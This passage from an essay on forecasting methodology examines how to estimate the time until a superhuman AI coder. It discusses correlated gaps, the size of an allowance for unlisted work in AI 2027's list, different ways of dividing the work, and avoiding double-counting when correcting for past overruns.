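Treating the gaps as independent makes the range much too narrow if the true correlation is 0.7. Most of the error is at the early end. The chance that AI crosses all seven gaps within 18 months is about 18% with a correlation of 0.7, but less than 1% if the gaps are independent. Assuming independence also makes the median 26 months too late. A forecaster who lists all the work and estimates every item well could therefore still predict too late a date with too much certainty.

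This mistake is easy to make because assuming independence simplifies the calculation. Jackson and colleagues observe that simpler risk models often treat their variables as independent or only weakly related.

An organiser can estimate the correlation by asking a forecaster a question such as "If working with large codebases takes three times as long as you expect, what is your new estimate for working without clear feedback?" If the two gaps have similar ranges and a correlation of 0.7, the second estimate should rise by a factor of 3^0.7, or about 2.2. A forecaster who wouldn't change their estimate thinks the gaps are independent.

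A computer can use the ranges and correlation to draw a length for each gap, add up the lengths, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle total is the median, and the totals that cut off the lowest and highest 10% are the ends of the 80% range.

### A larger catch-all in AI 2027's list

The list of seven gaps before AI 2027's superhuman coder is a good test case, though AI Futures Project no longer uses it. Lifland's catch-all adds 15% to his six named gaps, and at least three alternatives are defensible.

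A 35% catch-all would match the average overrun of software projects. A 70% catch-all would match the hospital teams' record of nine incidents of unlisted types and 13 of listed types. A 100% catch-all would double the estimate, a correction Kokotajlo once thought reasonable for his shortest forecasts.

The table applies these to Lifland's estimates. It treats each gap as lognormal and keeps the correlation of 0.7 that Lifland and Jurkovic used. Apart from the percentage, the first four columns of figures assume progress at the 2024 pace. The last column allows for AI's help with research. This roughly halves the time, because Lifland expected AI to be making software progress about 8.5 times faster by the end.

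| Catch-all as a share of the named gaps | Catch-all (months) | Sum of medians (months) | Median total (months) | Calendar months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (Lifland's estimate) | 5.5 | 42.5 | 52 | 26 |
| 35% | 13 | 50 | 62 | 31 |
| 70% | 26 | 63 | 78 | 39 |
| 100% | 37 | 74 | 90 | 45 |

Raising the catch-all to 35% delays the superhuman coder by about five months, from December 2028 in Lifland's original simulation to around May 2029. Raising it to 70% would move the date to early 2030, and 100% would move it to mid-2030. The 35% figure has the best support because it comes from software projects and measures effort. The hospital figure counts incidents, so it can't be used to estimate how long a forgotten research task would take.

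Five months is small compared with the uncertainty already in the estimates. With Lifland's own catch-all, the 80% range for the total is roughly 9 to 310 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Much of that range comes from the time-horizon gap, the time needed to go from tasks lasting hours to projects lasting a month. Halving the gap's median from 18 months to nine would reduce the total by about as much as the 35% catch-all adds.

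How the model works matters as much as a large allowance for unknown unknowns, so checking only whether the list is complete would miss part of what determines the forecast. In May 2025 Lifland changed how the simulation handled diminishing returns, growth in staff and computing power, and a few other things. Its median moved 15 months later, to March 2030, although the allowance for unknown unknowns stayed the same.

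### Divide the work in other ways

Any one way of dividing the work makes some tasks easy to overlook, so the fifth step is to make separate estimates using different divisions. AI 2027's seven gaps are mostly skills that AI lacks. Another forecaster could go through the stages of research, from having ideas to analysing results, and a third could start with small projects and work up to large ones.

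How forecasters divide a question should also affect how they calculate the answer. niplav suggests building a tree and deciding at each branch whether to estimate an event directly, multiply the probabilities of its conditions, or add the probabilities of separate scenarios. This lets forecasters stop dividing an event when its parts become harder to judge than the whole.

If three divisions of the work give medians of 30, 45 and 90 months, the simplest way to combine them is to take a third of the simulated totals from each. The combined range then reflects the disagreement between them. Averaging the three medians and keeping the range from one division would leave that disagreement out.

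Lifland and Jurkovic already used two methods. In April 2025, extending the time-horizon trend gave Lifland a median of August 2027, 16 months earlier than his median from the list of gaps. But the changes he made in May moved both medians later, by 18 and 15 months, because the two simulations treated research progress in much the same way. Averaging the medians would not have revealed this shared problem. Having different people make the estimates and build the models separately helps more.

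### Compare with past cases, but correct only once

The last step is to compare the result with an outside view, such as a trend in AI performance or the record of similar projects. The organiser should ask experts for this comparison explicitly, because they may not think to use the records they know, as Kahneman found with his curriculum team.

If the two forecasts disagree, forecasters should look for the reason before averaging them. The list may give a much earlier date because its catch-all for unlisted work is too small, or a much later one because it leaves out ways AI speeds up research. If nobody can explain the gap, the final range should at least cover both forecasts.

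Forecasters who adjust an estimate for past overruns can easily allow for the same forgotten work twice. Suppose past plans included a 10% buffer and still overran by 35%. An estimate with no buffer would need to be multiplied by 1.1 × 1.35, an increase of about 49%, to match past experience. An estimate that already has the same 10% buffer needs only the 35% increase. One that already has a 49% catch-all needs no increase, so adding the usual 35% would be double-counting.

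An allowance can also be built into another part of a forecast. Lifland's requirement of a ten-year time horizon already included about 19 months, at a steady pace, for difficulties that METR's tests leave out. In his list of gaps, the medians for large codebases, poor feedback, parallel projects, specialisation and unknown unknowns add up to 17.6 months. The two allowances overlap heavily, though not completely, so someone who took the date from the ten-year requirement and then added the gaps would count much of the same work twice.

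The safest practice is to keep one estimate without any allowance for unlisted work and to record each addition to it, with the reason. Lifland added extra time to his simulation by instinct, which had about the same effect as raising his catch-all to 70% would have. A critic who thought 70% was right should therefore have left Lifland's overall forecast of 2030 roughly unchanged. Raising the catch-all as well would have counted much the same allowance twice and moved the forecast into 2031.
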